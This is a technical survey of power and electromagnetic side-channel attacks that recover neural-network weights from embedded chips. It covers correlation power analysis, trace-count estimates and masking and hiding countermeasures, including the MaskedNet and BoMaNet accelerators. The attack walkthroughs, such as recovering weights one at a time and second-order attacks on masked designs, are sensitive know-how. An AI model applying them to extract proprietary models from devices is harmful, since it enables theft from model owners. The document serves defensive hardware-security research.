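# Masking, Hiding and Noise Countermeasures Against Power Analysis of Neural Networks

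## How power analysis recovers the weights of a neural network

Power analysis recovers secrets from a chip by measuring how much electricity it draws while it computes. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described the statistical form of the attack in 1999, targeting encryption keys. Kocher (2011) wrote in *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis* that people had since mounted such attacks against hundreds of devices, from tiny single-purpose chips to complex ones with noisy power measurements. Instead of measuring the power line, an attacker can hold a probe close to the chip to pick up the electromagnetic (EM) emission from the same currents, then apply the same statistical methods.

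Power analysis also works on chips that run neural networks. The secret there is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its job. A company may spend a great deal on training them and then ship them inside a camera, a drone or a sensor. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that attackers can often physically reach such devices, and that cheap ones have little protection against tampering.

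### What a neuron computes, and why its power draw depends on the data

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by its own weights w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer; in a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across an image. In both cases, the hardware performs one multiply-accumulate (MAC) after another and writes the running total into a register, a short row of memory cells, after each one. After i steps, the register holds the partial sum zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + wᵢxᵢ.

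Nearly all digital chips use CMOS transistors, which draw a burst of power when they switch. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the standard formula for this dynamic power, P = α·C·V²·f, where C is the load capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the switching frequency and α the fraction of time the transistors spend switching. On a given chip at a steady voltage and clock rate, α is the factor that changes with the data. If the chip overwrites a register holding 10110010 with 11011001, five bits flip. If only one bit had flipped, the register would have drawn slightly less power.

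An attacker needs a leakage model, a rule for predicting power consumption from data. The Hamming distance counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another, which suits a register that already holds a partial sum. The Hamming weight counts the 1 bits in a single value, and it equals the Hamming distance when the previous value was all zeros, as happens on many microcontrollers. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used the Hamming weight because its target chips reset the data bus to zero before every instruction. Both models are crude because they treat all bits alike and ignore the difference in power between a flip from 0 to 1 and a flip from 1 to 0, but they only have to be right on average.

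### Guessing one weight at a time

Suppose a weight has 8 bits and therefore 256 possible values. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs, records a power trace for each, and aligns the traces so that each operation occurs at the same point in all of them. For every input and every guess at the weight, the attacker then calculates how many bits of the register would flip if the guess were right. Say the register holds 20 (binary 0010100) and the next input is 6. If the weight is 7, the new partial sum is 62 (0111110) and three bits flip. If the weight is 8, the new partial sum is 68 (1000100) and two bits flip. One trace is not enough to tell which guess is right, because the difference is too small to see among the power used by the rest of the chip, but over thousands of inputs the two guesses produce different lists of predictions.

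Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares each list with the measurements. If hᵢ is the predicted number of flips for trace i and pᵢ the power measured at some moment in that trace, the score of the guess is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

with bars for averages. The attacker need not know when the MAC takes place. Nagpal (2024), in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture on the same procedure for encryption keys, simply computes the score at every moment of the trace. The guess with the highest score anywhere, positive or negative, wins.

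The next weight takes another 256 guesses. Predicting zᵢ requires zᵢ₋₁, which the attacker can calculate only by knowing all the earlier weights of that neuron, so the attacker recovers the weights in order. Once the attacker knows every weight in a layer, they can compute the layer's outputs and use them as the known inputs for the next layer. Recovering the weights one at a time takes little computation, because each needs only 256 guesses. However, it makes the attack somewhat fragile, since a badly wrong weight spoils the predictions for those that follow.

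The first weight is harder to recover than the later ones. Multiplying by 6 instead of 3 only shifts the binary product one place to the left. For example, 5·3 is 1111 and 5·6 is 11110, and both contain four 1 bits. When the register starts from zero, weight guesses that differ only by such a shift therefore predict the same power across inputs. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, met a second obstacle when they attacked a single 8-bit MAC unit on an FPGA. The unit loaded the next input as it stored its first product, and the loading dominated the trace, so the correct weight did not rank first among the guesses. They then attacked the next register update and guessed the first two weights together. This took 2¹⁶ = 65,536 guesses instead of 256 and recovered both weights exactly. An attacker can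 then recover the later weights one at a time.

### CSI NN

This field starts with CSI NN, which Batina and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2019. Earlier attempts to extract networks through physical or timing signals had exploited quirks of particular designs or needed the original training data. The CSI NN attack needed only known inputs and an EM probe. Batina and colleagues developed it on an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller with clean signals, then applied it to a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz.

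Most of the architecture was easy to recover. The team could identify the activation function from its timing. On the smaller chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average and softmax, a function common in output layers, took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions, had similar averages, but their timing varied with the input in different ways. Individual neurons could be seen by eye as repeating patterns in the trace. Layer boundaries were harder to see, so the team ran CPA on a neuron twice, first assuming that it received the network's inputs and then that it received the outputs of neurons already recovered, and kept the assumption that gave the stronger correlation.

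The weights on these chips were 32-bit floating-point numbers: one sign bit, eight bits of exponent and 23 of mantissa (the digits of the number). Guessing all 32 bits together would mean testing four billion candidates, which is infeasible. But the 8-bit chip stores each number one byte at a time, and each byte leaks separately, so an attacker can recover the four bytes one by one from the same traces. *SCA Strikes Back*, a shorter account of the work by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, reports that identifying a weight took around 200 traces. The Cortex-M3 required about twice as many.

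The recovered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. A network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits, had an accuracy of 98.16%, and the recovered copy had 98.15%. For a convolutional network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, accuracy fell from 78.47% in the original to 78.11% in the copy. The effort grew in proportion to the number of weights, and the attacker could reuse the same traces for different parts of the network.

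Conditions favoured the attack because the chips ran operations one at a time and had no protection against measurement, and the team had opened the packages to get the probe closer. Batina and colleagues argue that better antennas would make opening the package unnecessary, but they did not test this. They knew of no publicly available network implementation with any protection against such attacks. Two years later, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, knew of no attack on a protected implementation.

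### How many traces an attack needs

The cost of an attack is mostly the cost of collecting traces, and this depends on how strongly the right guess correlates with the measurements. Call that correlation ρ. Standaert (2016), in *Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis*, states the rule as c/ρ², where c is a small constant that depends on the number of candidates and on how sure the attacker wants to be. The standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, has a rule of thumb that puts the constant at about 28:

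number of traces ≈ 28/ρ²

A correlation of 0.1 then calls for about 2,800 traces, and one of 0.01 for about 280,000.

The 28 can be derived using Ronald Fisher's transformation, ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which turns a measured correlation r into a quantity that is approximately normally distributed across experiments, with variance 1/(n − 3) after n traces. Telling a guess with correlation ρ from a guess with correlation zero, with an error probability of 1 in 10,000, requires their transformed correlations to be 3.72 standard deviations of their difference apart. For small ρ, this gives n ≈ 3 + 2·3.72²/ρ², and 2·3.72² is just under 28.

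The rule depends on wrong guesses having a correlation of zero. *One for All, All for One*, a paper on evaluating such attacks, reports that later research argued this is not always so. In neural networks it is often badly false, because two similar weights give similar products. On the FPGA of Brosch and colleagues, the right pair of weights reached a correlation of about 0.79, for which the rule predicts 45 traces, but the attack took about 20,000. The best wrong guess had reached 0.77, and the attacker has to distinguish between the two. Putting 0.79 and 0.77 into Fisher's formula in place of ρ and zero gives a little over 10,000 traces, which is at least the right order of magnitude. The rule also predicts too few traces for the convolutional network in CSI NN. With correlations of about 0.34 and 0.1 for two ways of storing the product, it gives some 240 and 2,800 traces, but Batina and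 colleagues needed around 10,000 and 50,000.

The constant is therefore unreliable for networks, and it usually underestimates how many traces the attacker needs. The inverse-square relationship is still useful. If a defence shrinks all the correlations by a factor of ten, the gap between right and wrong guesses also shrinks by a factor of about ten, and the attacker needs roughly a hundred times as many traces.

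Noise enters through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the part of the power draw that depends on the targeted data divided by the variance of everything else. If the noise is independent of the signal, and ρ₀ is the correlation that the leakage model would reach without any noise, then

ρ = ρ₀ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

When the SNR is small, ρ² is nearly proportional to it, so the number of traces needed grows in proportion to the noise variance. In Standaert's example of a cipher, if 10 traces break a circuit that handles 8 bits at a time, a 32-bit circuit takes about 40 traces when the attacker predicts only 8 of the bits, and a 128-bit circuit takes about 160. Each step increases both the security and the size of the circuit by a factor of four.

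An attacker can also reduce noise by feeding the device the same input repeatedly and averaging the traces. Batina and colleagues averaged ten traces per input on their larger networks, which cuts the variance of random electrical noise to a tenth. Averaging does not remove the power variation from other computations that repeat with the input, so parallel hardware is harder to attack even when it wasn't designed for security. Brosch and colleagues ran several neurons in parallel on the same input and measured the power of the whole chip. With eight or more neurons, they could no longer single out a correct weight using 100,000 traces. In noise-free simulations, the limit was about 15 neurons, at an SNR of roughly 0.045. Their result applies to attacks on total power, and they expect that a small EM probe over part of the chip could still pick up signals from few enough neurons for an attack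 to succeed.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Attacking a protected design in full is slow, so engineers usually begin with a quicker check, the leakage t-test (TVLA, for Test Vector Leakage Assessment). They record one group of traces in which the device always processes the same fixed input and another in which the inputs are random. At each moment in the trace they compute

t = (m_f − m_r) / √( s_f²/n_f + s_r²/n_r )

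where m is the mean power of the fixed or random group at that moment, s² its variance and n the number of traces in it. A value beyond 4.5 in either direction counts as leakage. Chance alone would produce one less than once in 100,000 tries at any single moment, although a trace may have thousands of moments. The test needs no leakage model and no guess about a weight, which explains its popularity. An international standard for testing cryptographic modules, ISO/IEC 17825:2016, uses it as the only measure of vulnerability to this kind of attack, as Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, note. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a pass means little without that number beside it, and even then a pass is not proof that an attack would fail.

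Guessing entropy measures the outcome of an actual attack. CPA ranks all the candidate values for a weight. Evaluators repeat the attack and average the rank of the correct value, often expressing the result in bits as a base-2 logarithm, so that rank 1 is zero bits and rank 16 is four. If the traces reveal nothing about an 8-bit weight, the average rank is near 128, or seven bits. A t-test shows only that there is leakage, while a plot of guessing entropy against the number of traces shows how quickly the attack closes in on the correct value.

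### Who the attacker is, and how a network differs from a cipher

Work on defences mostly assumes an attacker who has the device, knows the network's architecture, can feed it chosen inputs, and lacks only the weights. The attacker is passive, which means they can send inputs but do not disturb the chip with voltage spikes or laser pulses. Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish a black-box setting, in which the architecture is also secret, from a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows part of the model. Attacks, including CSI NN, more often assume the black-box setting. It makes sense for a defence to assume that the attacker knows the architecture, since CSI NN showed how readily it leaks. The device is assumed to have ordinary safeguards, such as blocked memory readout, because without them the attacker would not need to measure power. An attacker may want the weights because, as Brosch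 and colleagues mention, a stolen copy helps in designing inputs that fool the original and can reveal information about the training data.

Nearly every tool in this setting comes from cryptography and fits neural networks imperfectly, partly because a network has far more secrets than a cipher. The widely used cipher AES-128 has a 16-byte key, so a power attack that guesses one byte at a time tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in all. The digit-reading network from CSI NN, small by modern standards, has about 279,000 weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe millions or even billions of parameters, which leak differently from layer to layer. More secrets mean more work for the attacker, who must recover them one by one, and for the defender, who must protect every multiplication. A convolutional layer also uses the same weight at many positions in an image, so one trace can contain many observations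 of that weight.

Neural networks also use different arithmetic from ciphers. Ciphers operate on short, fixed-length bit strings, largely with XOR and lookup tables, and the tables scramble their input so thoroughly that a wrong key guess gives nearly random predictions. Networks add and multiply integers or floating-point numbers, then apply a non-linear activation function such as ReLU, which requires checking whether a number is negative. Defences suited to XOR need extra work to protect addition.

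A neural network can also tolerate small errors in its weights, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless. In one of the CSI NN experiments, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, which Batina and colleagues rightly counted as a success. In the digit-reading network, an average error of about 0.0025 per weight reduced accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Neighbouring weights resemble each other, which makes the exact value hard to determine but also means that the attacker may not need it. Guessing entropy can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. If the right weight ranks fifth, behind four values that differ from it in the last digit, the attacker's top guess is still close to the right value.

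### Hiding and masking

Batina and colleagues suggested defences from both main families used in cryptography, hiding and masking. Hiding leaves the computation as it is but makes the link between data and power consumption harder to detect. A device can run its multiplications in a fresh random order for every input, insert random pauses or dummy operations, use circuits built to draw the same power whatever the data, or add noise. All of these lower the correlation ρ, and the number of traces the attacker needs grows as 1/ρ². How well a technique protects the weights depends on how far it lowers ρ and on whether the attacker can reverse part of its effect, for instance by realigning traces that random pauses have shifted.

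Masking randomizes the values a device computes with. Before using a sensitive value x, the device draws a random number r and works with the two shares x − r and r, wrapping around at a fixed size so that each share on its own is uniformly random. An attacker learns nothing about x from power consumption that depends on only one share, and so has to combine leakage from both, which multiplies the noise of one measurement by the noise of the other. According to Standaert, the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the amount of computation grows only with its square. Masking therefore gives far more protection for the added computation than noise alone, but only if the measurements of each share are noisy and the shares leak independently.

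## How masking works on a neuron

A masked device computes on random shares and recombines them only for a result that anyone may see. Most of a neuron's arithmetic is easy to compute on shares, but the activation function is not.

### Shares, uniformity and order

To split a value x into n shares, the device draws n − 1 of them at random and calculates the last from x and the others. In arithmetic masking, the shares add up to x modulo a fixed number L:

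x = x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁ mod L

In Boolean masking, they combine by XOR (written ⊕), which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they differ:

x = x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ₋₁

According to Masure and Standaert in *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, any incomplete set of shares must be uniformly random, whatever the value of x. This uniformity protects x. With two shares modulo 256, for example, each of the 256 possible values of x₁ gives a different x₀ = x − x₁ for a given x, so x₀ also takes all 256 values equally often. An attacker who reads only x₀ = 57 therefore learns nothing about x.

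This only works because the subtraction wraps around at 256, so the result has no separate sign bit. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) shows that with ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result, the sign of the share x − r leaks information about x. If x and the random number r both have 8 bits, x − r is positive about 75% of the time when x is above 128, but only about 25% of the time when x is below 128.

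The formal definition of order uses the probing model, which Ishai, Sahai and Wagner introduced in 2003. In this model, the attacker may choose up to d wires in the circuit and read their values exactly. Groß (2018) explains in *Domain-Oriented Masking* that the circuit is secure at order d if those readings together reveal nothing about the secret. Splitting a value into d + 1 shares provides this security while the value is stored, since d probes always miss at least one share. The designer must then preserve it through every step of the computation.

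### The weighted sum

Additions are easy to mask because the device can sum each share separately. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 100 and 30, with weights +1 and −1, so the correct sum is 70. The device works modulo 256. It splits 100 into the shares 57 and 43, and 30 into the shares 200 and 86, which add up to 286, or 30 modulo 256.

| | True value | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
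| Input with weight +1 | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| Input with weight −1 | 30 | 200 | 86 |
| Weighted sum | 70 | 113 | 213 |

The first share of the sum is 57 − 200 = −143, which wraps to 113. The second is 43 − 86 = −43, which wraps to 213. They add up to 326, which wraps to 70. The device never needed to combine the two columns. A bias is simpler, because the device adds it to only one share.

For n shares, this takes n times as many additions. Each weight may be any integer, since multiplying every share of an input by w multiplies the input by w. The modulus must be large enough for the true sum, or a large positive sum would wrap around to a negative one. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) reports that a digit-reading network built on modular arithmetic had an error rate of 35.86% with a modulus of 2¹³ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵.

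### Why the sign needs both shares

The neuron then applies its activation function. ReLU and the activation of a binarized network both depend on whether the sum is negative. Computers usually store signed numbers in two's complement. With 8 bits, 0 to 127 stand for themselves and 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so the top bit is 1 exactly when the number is negative.

An attacker who knows only the first share in the example, 113, cannot tell whether the sum is negative. Adding the actual second share, 213, gives 70, but a second share of 100 would give a sum of 213, which stands for −43. Half of the 256 possible second shares make the sum negative. Likewise, the second share alone does not determine the sign.

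*Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the top bits of both shares are not enough to determine the sign of the sum. In binary, 113 is 01110001 and 213 is 11010101. The XOR of the top bits is 1, which would make the sum negative. But the lower seven bits, worth 113 and 85, add up to 198. Because this exceeds 127, a 1 carries into the top position, so the top bit becomes 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and the sum is positive.

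The carry depends on all the lower bits of both shares. If a and b are the bits of the two shares at some position, and c is the carry into it, then the carry out of it is

c′ = ab ⊕ c(a ⊕ b)

The device has to evaluate this formula without any wire holding a value that depends on the secret sum. The formula's XORs are easy to mask because the device can apply them to each share separately, but its products are harder to mask.

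### Multiplying two shared bits

The product of two bits is the output of an AND gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If each bit has two Boolean shares, the product expands into four:

xy = (x₀ ⊕ x₁)(y₀ ⊕ y₁) = x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁ ⊕ x₁y₀ ⊕ x₁y₁

Each of these four products is safe by itself, because it contains only one share of x and one of y, but adding them can leak information about x or y. For instance, x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁ equals x₀y, which is always 0 when y is 0 but is 1 half the time when y is 1. A single probe on the wire carrying this sum would give information about y.

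Groß's domain-oriented gadget avoids this with one fresh random bit r. He assigns the shares numbered 0 to one part of the circuit and those numbered 1 to another, and calls these parts domains. The products x₀y₀ and x₁y₁ each stay within a domain. The cross-products x₀y₁ and x₁y₀ mix the two, so the gadget XORs r into both and stores the results in registers. In the next clock cycle, it compresses the four terms into two output shares:

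q₀ = x₀y₀ ⊕ (x₀y₁ ⊕ r)
q₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ (x₁y₀ ⊕ r)

The two copies of r cancel when the shares combine, so q₀ ⊕ q₁ = xy. For example, let x = 1 with shares 1 and 0, y = 1 with shares 0 and 1, and r = 1. Of the four products, only x₀y₁ is 1, so q₀ = 0 and q₁ = 1. Their XOR is 1, which equals xy.

The registers matter because signals in a circuit arrive at slightly different times. If x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ were combined before r arrived, the wire would briefly carry x₀y, a glitch that leaks y. Preventing this takes an extra clock cycle per multiplication. Threshold implementations, an older approach, also deal with glitches but need three shares for first-order protection. Groß counts 13 AND gates and 12 XOR gates in one version of the threshold multiplier, whereas the formulas above need four of each.

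The gadget also requires the sharings of x and y to be independent. If a designer used it to multiply x by itself with the same shares, one of the cross-products would be x₀x₁, which depends on x. It is always 0 when x is 1, because the shares differ, but it is 1 half the time when x is 0, because they are equal. The designer can prevent this by first refreshing one of the sharings, XORing a new random bit into both of its shares.

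### Why the cost grows with the square

With n shares, every share of x must be multiplied by every share of y, so one multiplication becomes n² products. The terms xᵢyⱼ and xⱼyᵢ can use the same random bit, so the gadget needs one random bit for each pair of domains, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Three shares take nine products and three random bits, and four shares take 16 products and six random bits. Groß also describes a variant that roughly halves the randomness but uses more registers and still needs n² products.

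Only multiplications of two shared values require this much work. When one factor is not shared, as with the weights in the example above, n products are enough. The overhead of masking a network therefore depends heavily on which values the designer shares.

### Converting between the two kinds of shares

A neuron needs arithmetic shares for its sum and Boolean shares for its sign. Using Boolean shares throughout would require a masked carry chain for every addition, because adding or subtracting the shares separately gives wrong answers. For example, 100 can be split into 57 ⊕ 93 and 30 into 200 ⊕ 214. Subtracting share by share modulo 256 gives 113 and 135, whose XOR is 246 instead of 70.

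A device cannot convert arithmetic shares to Boolean shares by adding the two together, because that would expose the secret. One method splits every bit of each arithmetic share into Boolean shares, then adds them with an ordinary binary adder that has masked gadgets in place of the AND gates. The sum comes out in Boolean shares, and the XOR of their top bits is its sign. For a binarized network, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues build only the part of the adder that computes the top bit. They arrange it as a tree, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of bits.

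The next layer has to add up the results, so the device must also convert back. Louis Goubin published a neat method for this in 2001. Given x = x₀ ⊕ x₁, the device wants a number A such that A + x₁ = x modulo 256, but it must not compute x on the way. Goubin used the fact that the function f(s) = (x₀ ⊕ s) − s has a simple structure under XOR, which means that for any random number g,

A = f(x₁) = f(g) ⊕ f(g ⊕ x₁) ⊕ x₀

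Take x = 100 with Boolean shares 57 and 93, and g = 10. Then f(10) = 51 − 10 = 41. Since 10 ⊕ 93 = 87, the other term is f(87) = 110 − 87 = 23. The result is 41 ⊕ 23 ⊕ 57 = 7, and 7 + 93 = 100. The device never handled 100 itself. *Bake It Till You Make It* (Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues) notes that Goubin's conversions protect only at first order, and that higher orders need later algorithms.

Athanasiou and colleagues combine these steps into a masked ReLU. They convert the sum x to Boolean shares, take the top bit of each share and flip one of these bits. The resulting bits are shares of a bit s, which is 1 when x is not negative. They then convert s back to arithmetic shares and multiply it by x, which gives x if s is 1 and zero otherwise. The multiplication works like the gadget above, with addition and subtraction in place of XOR.

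Here s and x come from the same shares, so the multiplication would be unsafe if their sharings were still related. Athanasiou and colleagues solve this by designing every gadget so that each of its output shares, taken alone, is uniformly random and independent of the input shares. This property, strong non-interference, lets a designer chain gadgets without checking each combination. It requires five fresh random numbers per ReLU, two for each conversion and one for the multiplication.

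The device can also use the sign test to find the larger of two numbers. It subtracts one from the other on shares and tests the sign of the difference. Pooling layers that keep the largest value in each patch of an image can work this way, as can the final step of choosing the class with the highest score.

### Sharing the inputs or also the weights

Mohammadi and colleagues describe masking either weights or intermediate outputs. The two choices differ in overhead and in what they protect.

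MaskedNet and ModuloNET split the inputs and activations into random shares but leave the weights unshared. This still protects the weights, which are the secret, because CPA relies on predicting partial sums. An attacker who knows the true input still cannot predict a partial sum computed on random shares, whatever weight they guess. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues chose this approach because Boolean masking of binary weights would have taken up more chip area. Sharing the activations also hides them, which matters because they might reveal something about the user's data.

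The weight is still loaded from memory unmasked, and its value is the same at every inference. In the strict probing model, a single probe on the wire carrying the weight would read it. An attacker using CPA with known inputs gains little from a value that never changes, but one with a second device could record power traces of loading each possible weight and compare them with the target's. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues exclude such profiled attacks from their threat model.

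Athanasiou and colleagues also share the weights. The device stores them as shares and gives them new masks at each inference without ever recombining them. Each multiplication of an input a by a weight w then has four products, as in the gadget for bits, and the device adds them to two running totals:

c₀ ← c₀ + a₀w₁ + a₁w₀
c₁ ← c₁ + a₀w₀ + a₁w₁

Athanasiou and colleagues start the totals at −r and r instead of zero, so the same r masks every partial sum of the neuron. A neuron with 784 inputs then needs one random number for its weighted sum instead of 784. They proved that this shortcut reveals nothing to an attacker who can read only one intermediate value. It doesn't reduce the number of products, however, so splitting the weights into shares makes the number of products in every MAC grow quadratically with the number of shares.

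### How the attack effort grows

The benefit of masking comes from noise. Suppose a secret bit x has two Boolean shares, and an attacker measures each share as 0 or 1 plus random noise of variance σ². Each measurement averages ½ whether x is 0 or 1, so a first-order attack reveals nothing. But the shares are equal when x is 0 and different when x is 1. In a second-order attack, the attacker subtracts ½ from each measurement and multiplies the results. The product averages +¼ when x is 0 and −¼ when x is 1.

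The gap between these two averages is fixed, but the variance of the product is about σ² · σ² = σ⁴ when the noise is strong. The number of traces needed to see the gap grows in proportion to that variance. With n shares, the attacker has to multiply n noisy measurements, and the effort becomes

number of traces ∝ (1/SNR)ⁿ

where the SNR is that of a single share. Chari and colleagues first analysed this setting in 1999. Prouff and Rivain, in *Masking against Side Channel Attacks*, describe their model, in which an attacker sees every share of a bit through Gaussian noise. In simulations by Masure, in *Prouff & Rivain’s Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, each added share cut the leaked information by about the same factor at a given high noise level.

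The table compares this growth with the resources a masked multiplication needs. The trace counts are relative, because a real attack would need a constant multiple of them.

| Shares | Order | Products per multiplication | Fresh random bits | Traces at SNR 0.01 | Traces at SNR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmasked) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
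| 4 | 3 | 16 | 6 | 100,000,000 | 1 |

At an SNR of 0.01, each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by a hundred, but at an SNR of 1, masking adds almost no protection, however many shares the designer uses. The formula is only reliable below an SNR of about 0.1, but masking fails at high SNR because an attacker who can read each share almost directly from the trace can recombine them. Without any noise, the product in the example above is exactly +¼ or −¼, so one trace reveals the bit.

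In MaskedNet, Dubey and colleagues tested masking with two shares on a low-noise FPGA board. With the random numbers switched off, an attack succeeded after about 200 traces. With them on, the team found no first-order leakage in their attacks with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700, roughly 18 times as many as without the random numbers. They expect all of these attacks to need more traces on a noisier device.

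The proven minimum number of traces an attacker needs is lower than the rule of thumb predicts. For ciphers, Masure and Standaert derived a minimum that grows as (1/(4nδ))ⁿ, where n is the number of shares and δ is the information, in bits, that one wire leaks about its value. A measurement with an SNR of 0.01 carries at most about 0.007 bits, which gives a factor of about 300 for two shares and about 1,600 for three, compared with 10,000 and 1,000,000 in the table. The n inside the brackets is there because a masked multiplication uses each share n times, which gives the attacker more chances to measure it. At an SNR of 1, the formula gives less than one trace, so it guarantees no protection.

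Noise from neurons running in parallel may make masking unnecessary. Brosch and colleagues argue that an accelerator with enough neurons working on the same input needs masking only if the attacker can hold an EM probe over a small part of the chip.

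## Masked hardware for binarized networks

Between 2019 and 2022, Aydin Aysu's group at North Carolina State University, working with Intel, built MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET, three masked accelerators for binarized networks. In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1, and so is every activation after the input layer, so the chip can store each as a single bit. Multiplying an input pixel by a weight either keeps the pixel or negates it. In later layers, an XNOR gate multiplies a weight by an activation, returning 1 when the two bits are equal.

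All three designs classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each design has three hidden layers of about a thousand neurons each, and ten outputs, for a total of about 2.9 million weights. The size of an FPGA design is usually given as the number of lookup tables (small memories that take the place of logic gates) and flip-flops (which store one bit each) it uses.

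### MaskedNet

MaskedNet, submitted in 2019 and published in 2020, is a large and fast circuit. Its ten-level tree of adders takes in all 784 pixels at once, each kept or negated according to its weight. The first level adds them in pairs, and each later level adds the previous level's sums in pairs. Registers between the levels let the tree start on a new neuron every clock cycle, so the unprotected version needs only 3,192 cycles per image. The hidden layers have 1,024 neurons, more than the tree has inputs, so a row of lookup tables first adds their one-bit products in pairs.

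Dubey and colleagues first attacked this unprotected circuit on a Kintex-7 FPGA running at 24 MHz. They targeted the registers after the second level of the tree. Each register holds the sum of four pixels with unknown signs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible guesses. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every group of four. The correct guess stood out after 40,000 to 45,000 traces. The guess with all four signs reversed also produced a peak, because it predicts the same sum with the opposite sign.

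The paper's headline figure for the unprotected design is the 200 traces mentioned earlier, which come from the masked circuit with its random numbers switched off. The larger figure is the better guide for the unprotected adder tree, and the group's later paper, *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu, 2023), again gives 45,000. The choice of figure affects how strong the defence appears, because the first-order attacks that failed against the masked circuit used 100,000 traces, which is 500 times 200 but only about two and a half times 40,000.

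To mask the tree, the hardware splits each pixel a into the shares r and a − r, where r is a fresh 8-bit random number. It sends all the shares of one kind through the tree and then all the shares of the other kind. Reusing the tree saves area but takes twice as long.

The tree works with ordinary signed numbers that don't wrap around, so the sign of the share a − r depends on the pixel. A weight of −1 reverses that sign. An attacker who knows the pixel and can read the sign bit over many traces can tell a weight of −1 from a weight of +1, even though the random number r changes every time.

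The team did not find a low-overhead way to mask the sign bit, so they hid it. Each adder computes its top bit using wave dynamic differential logic, which pairs every gate with one that gives the opposite output. Both outputs return to 0 before each operation, and exactly one then rises to 1, whatever the value of the bit. The other bits go through a normal adder. The power draw is constant only if the paired wires are equally hard to charge, and on the FPGA they were not quite equal. When the team sorted power traces by the true value of the sign bit, the two groups differed with 99.99% confidence after about 40,000 traces. They pointed out that a second-order attack on the activation function was easier, since it took only 3,700 traces.

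The activation function has to find the sign of the sum of two 19-bit shares. MaskedNet does this with a chain of 19 lookup tables. Each works out the carry from one bit position and combines it with a fresh random bit before passing it on. The chain takes 19 cycles but accepts a new neuron at every cycle. The result is a pair of Boolean shares, and multiplying it by the next layer's weight requires an XNOR on just one of them, because

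(a₁ ⊕ a₂) XNOR w = (a₁ XNOR w) ⊕ a₂

At the output, the hardware must find the largest of ten scores, each split into two arithmetic shares. To compare a₁ + a₂ with b₁ + b₂, it calculates a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁. These differences add up to the gap between the scores, so they are shares of that gap, and the same chain of lookup tables can find its sign. The hardware never adds two shares of the same score.

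The masked version takes 7,248 cycles per image, 2.3 times as many as the unprotected one. The abstract's figure of 2.8 times doesn't match the cycle counts. The masked version also uses 2.7 times as many lookup tables and 1.8 times as many flip-flops, or 2.3 times the area if the two are added.

### BoMaNet

The next design, *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), addressed the sign bit by replacing arithmetic masking with Boolean shares for every value in the network. XOR treats all bits alike, so the sign bit is as well masked as any other, but every addition needs a masked carry chain.

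BoMaNet computes the next carry from the bits a and b and the incoming carry c as ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca, and each of the three products needs a masked AND gate. BoMaNet uses Elena Trichina's gate, which starts with a fresh random bit and XORs the four products of shares into it one after another. It places flip-flops between these steps to prevent the same glitch that Groß's gadget has to avoid. With these flip-flops, each bit position takes five clock cycles, so a 20-bit addition takes 100 cycles and uses 60 random bits.

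Other parts of the network became simpler. The activation function is a single inverter on one share of the top bit, where MaskedNet needed 19 lookup tables. In the input layer, a masked lookup table selects the pixel or its negative according to the weight, then XORs the result with a random bit. The output layer uses the masked adder to subtract each score from the largest so far, and a masked selector keeps the larger of the two. The index of the winning class also stays in shares.

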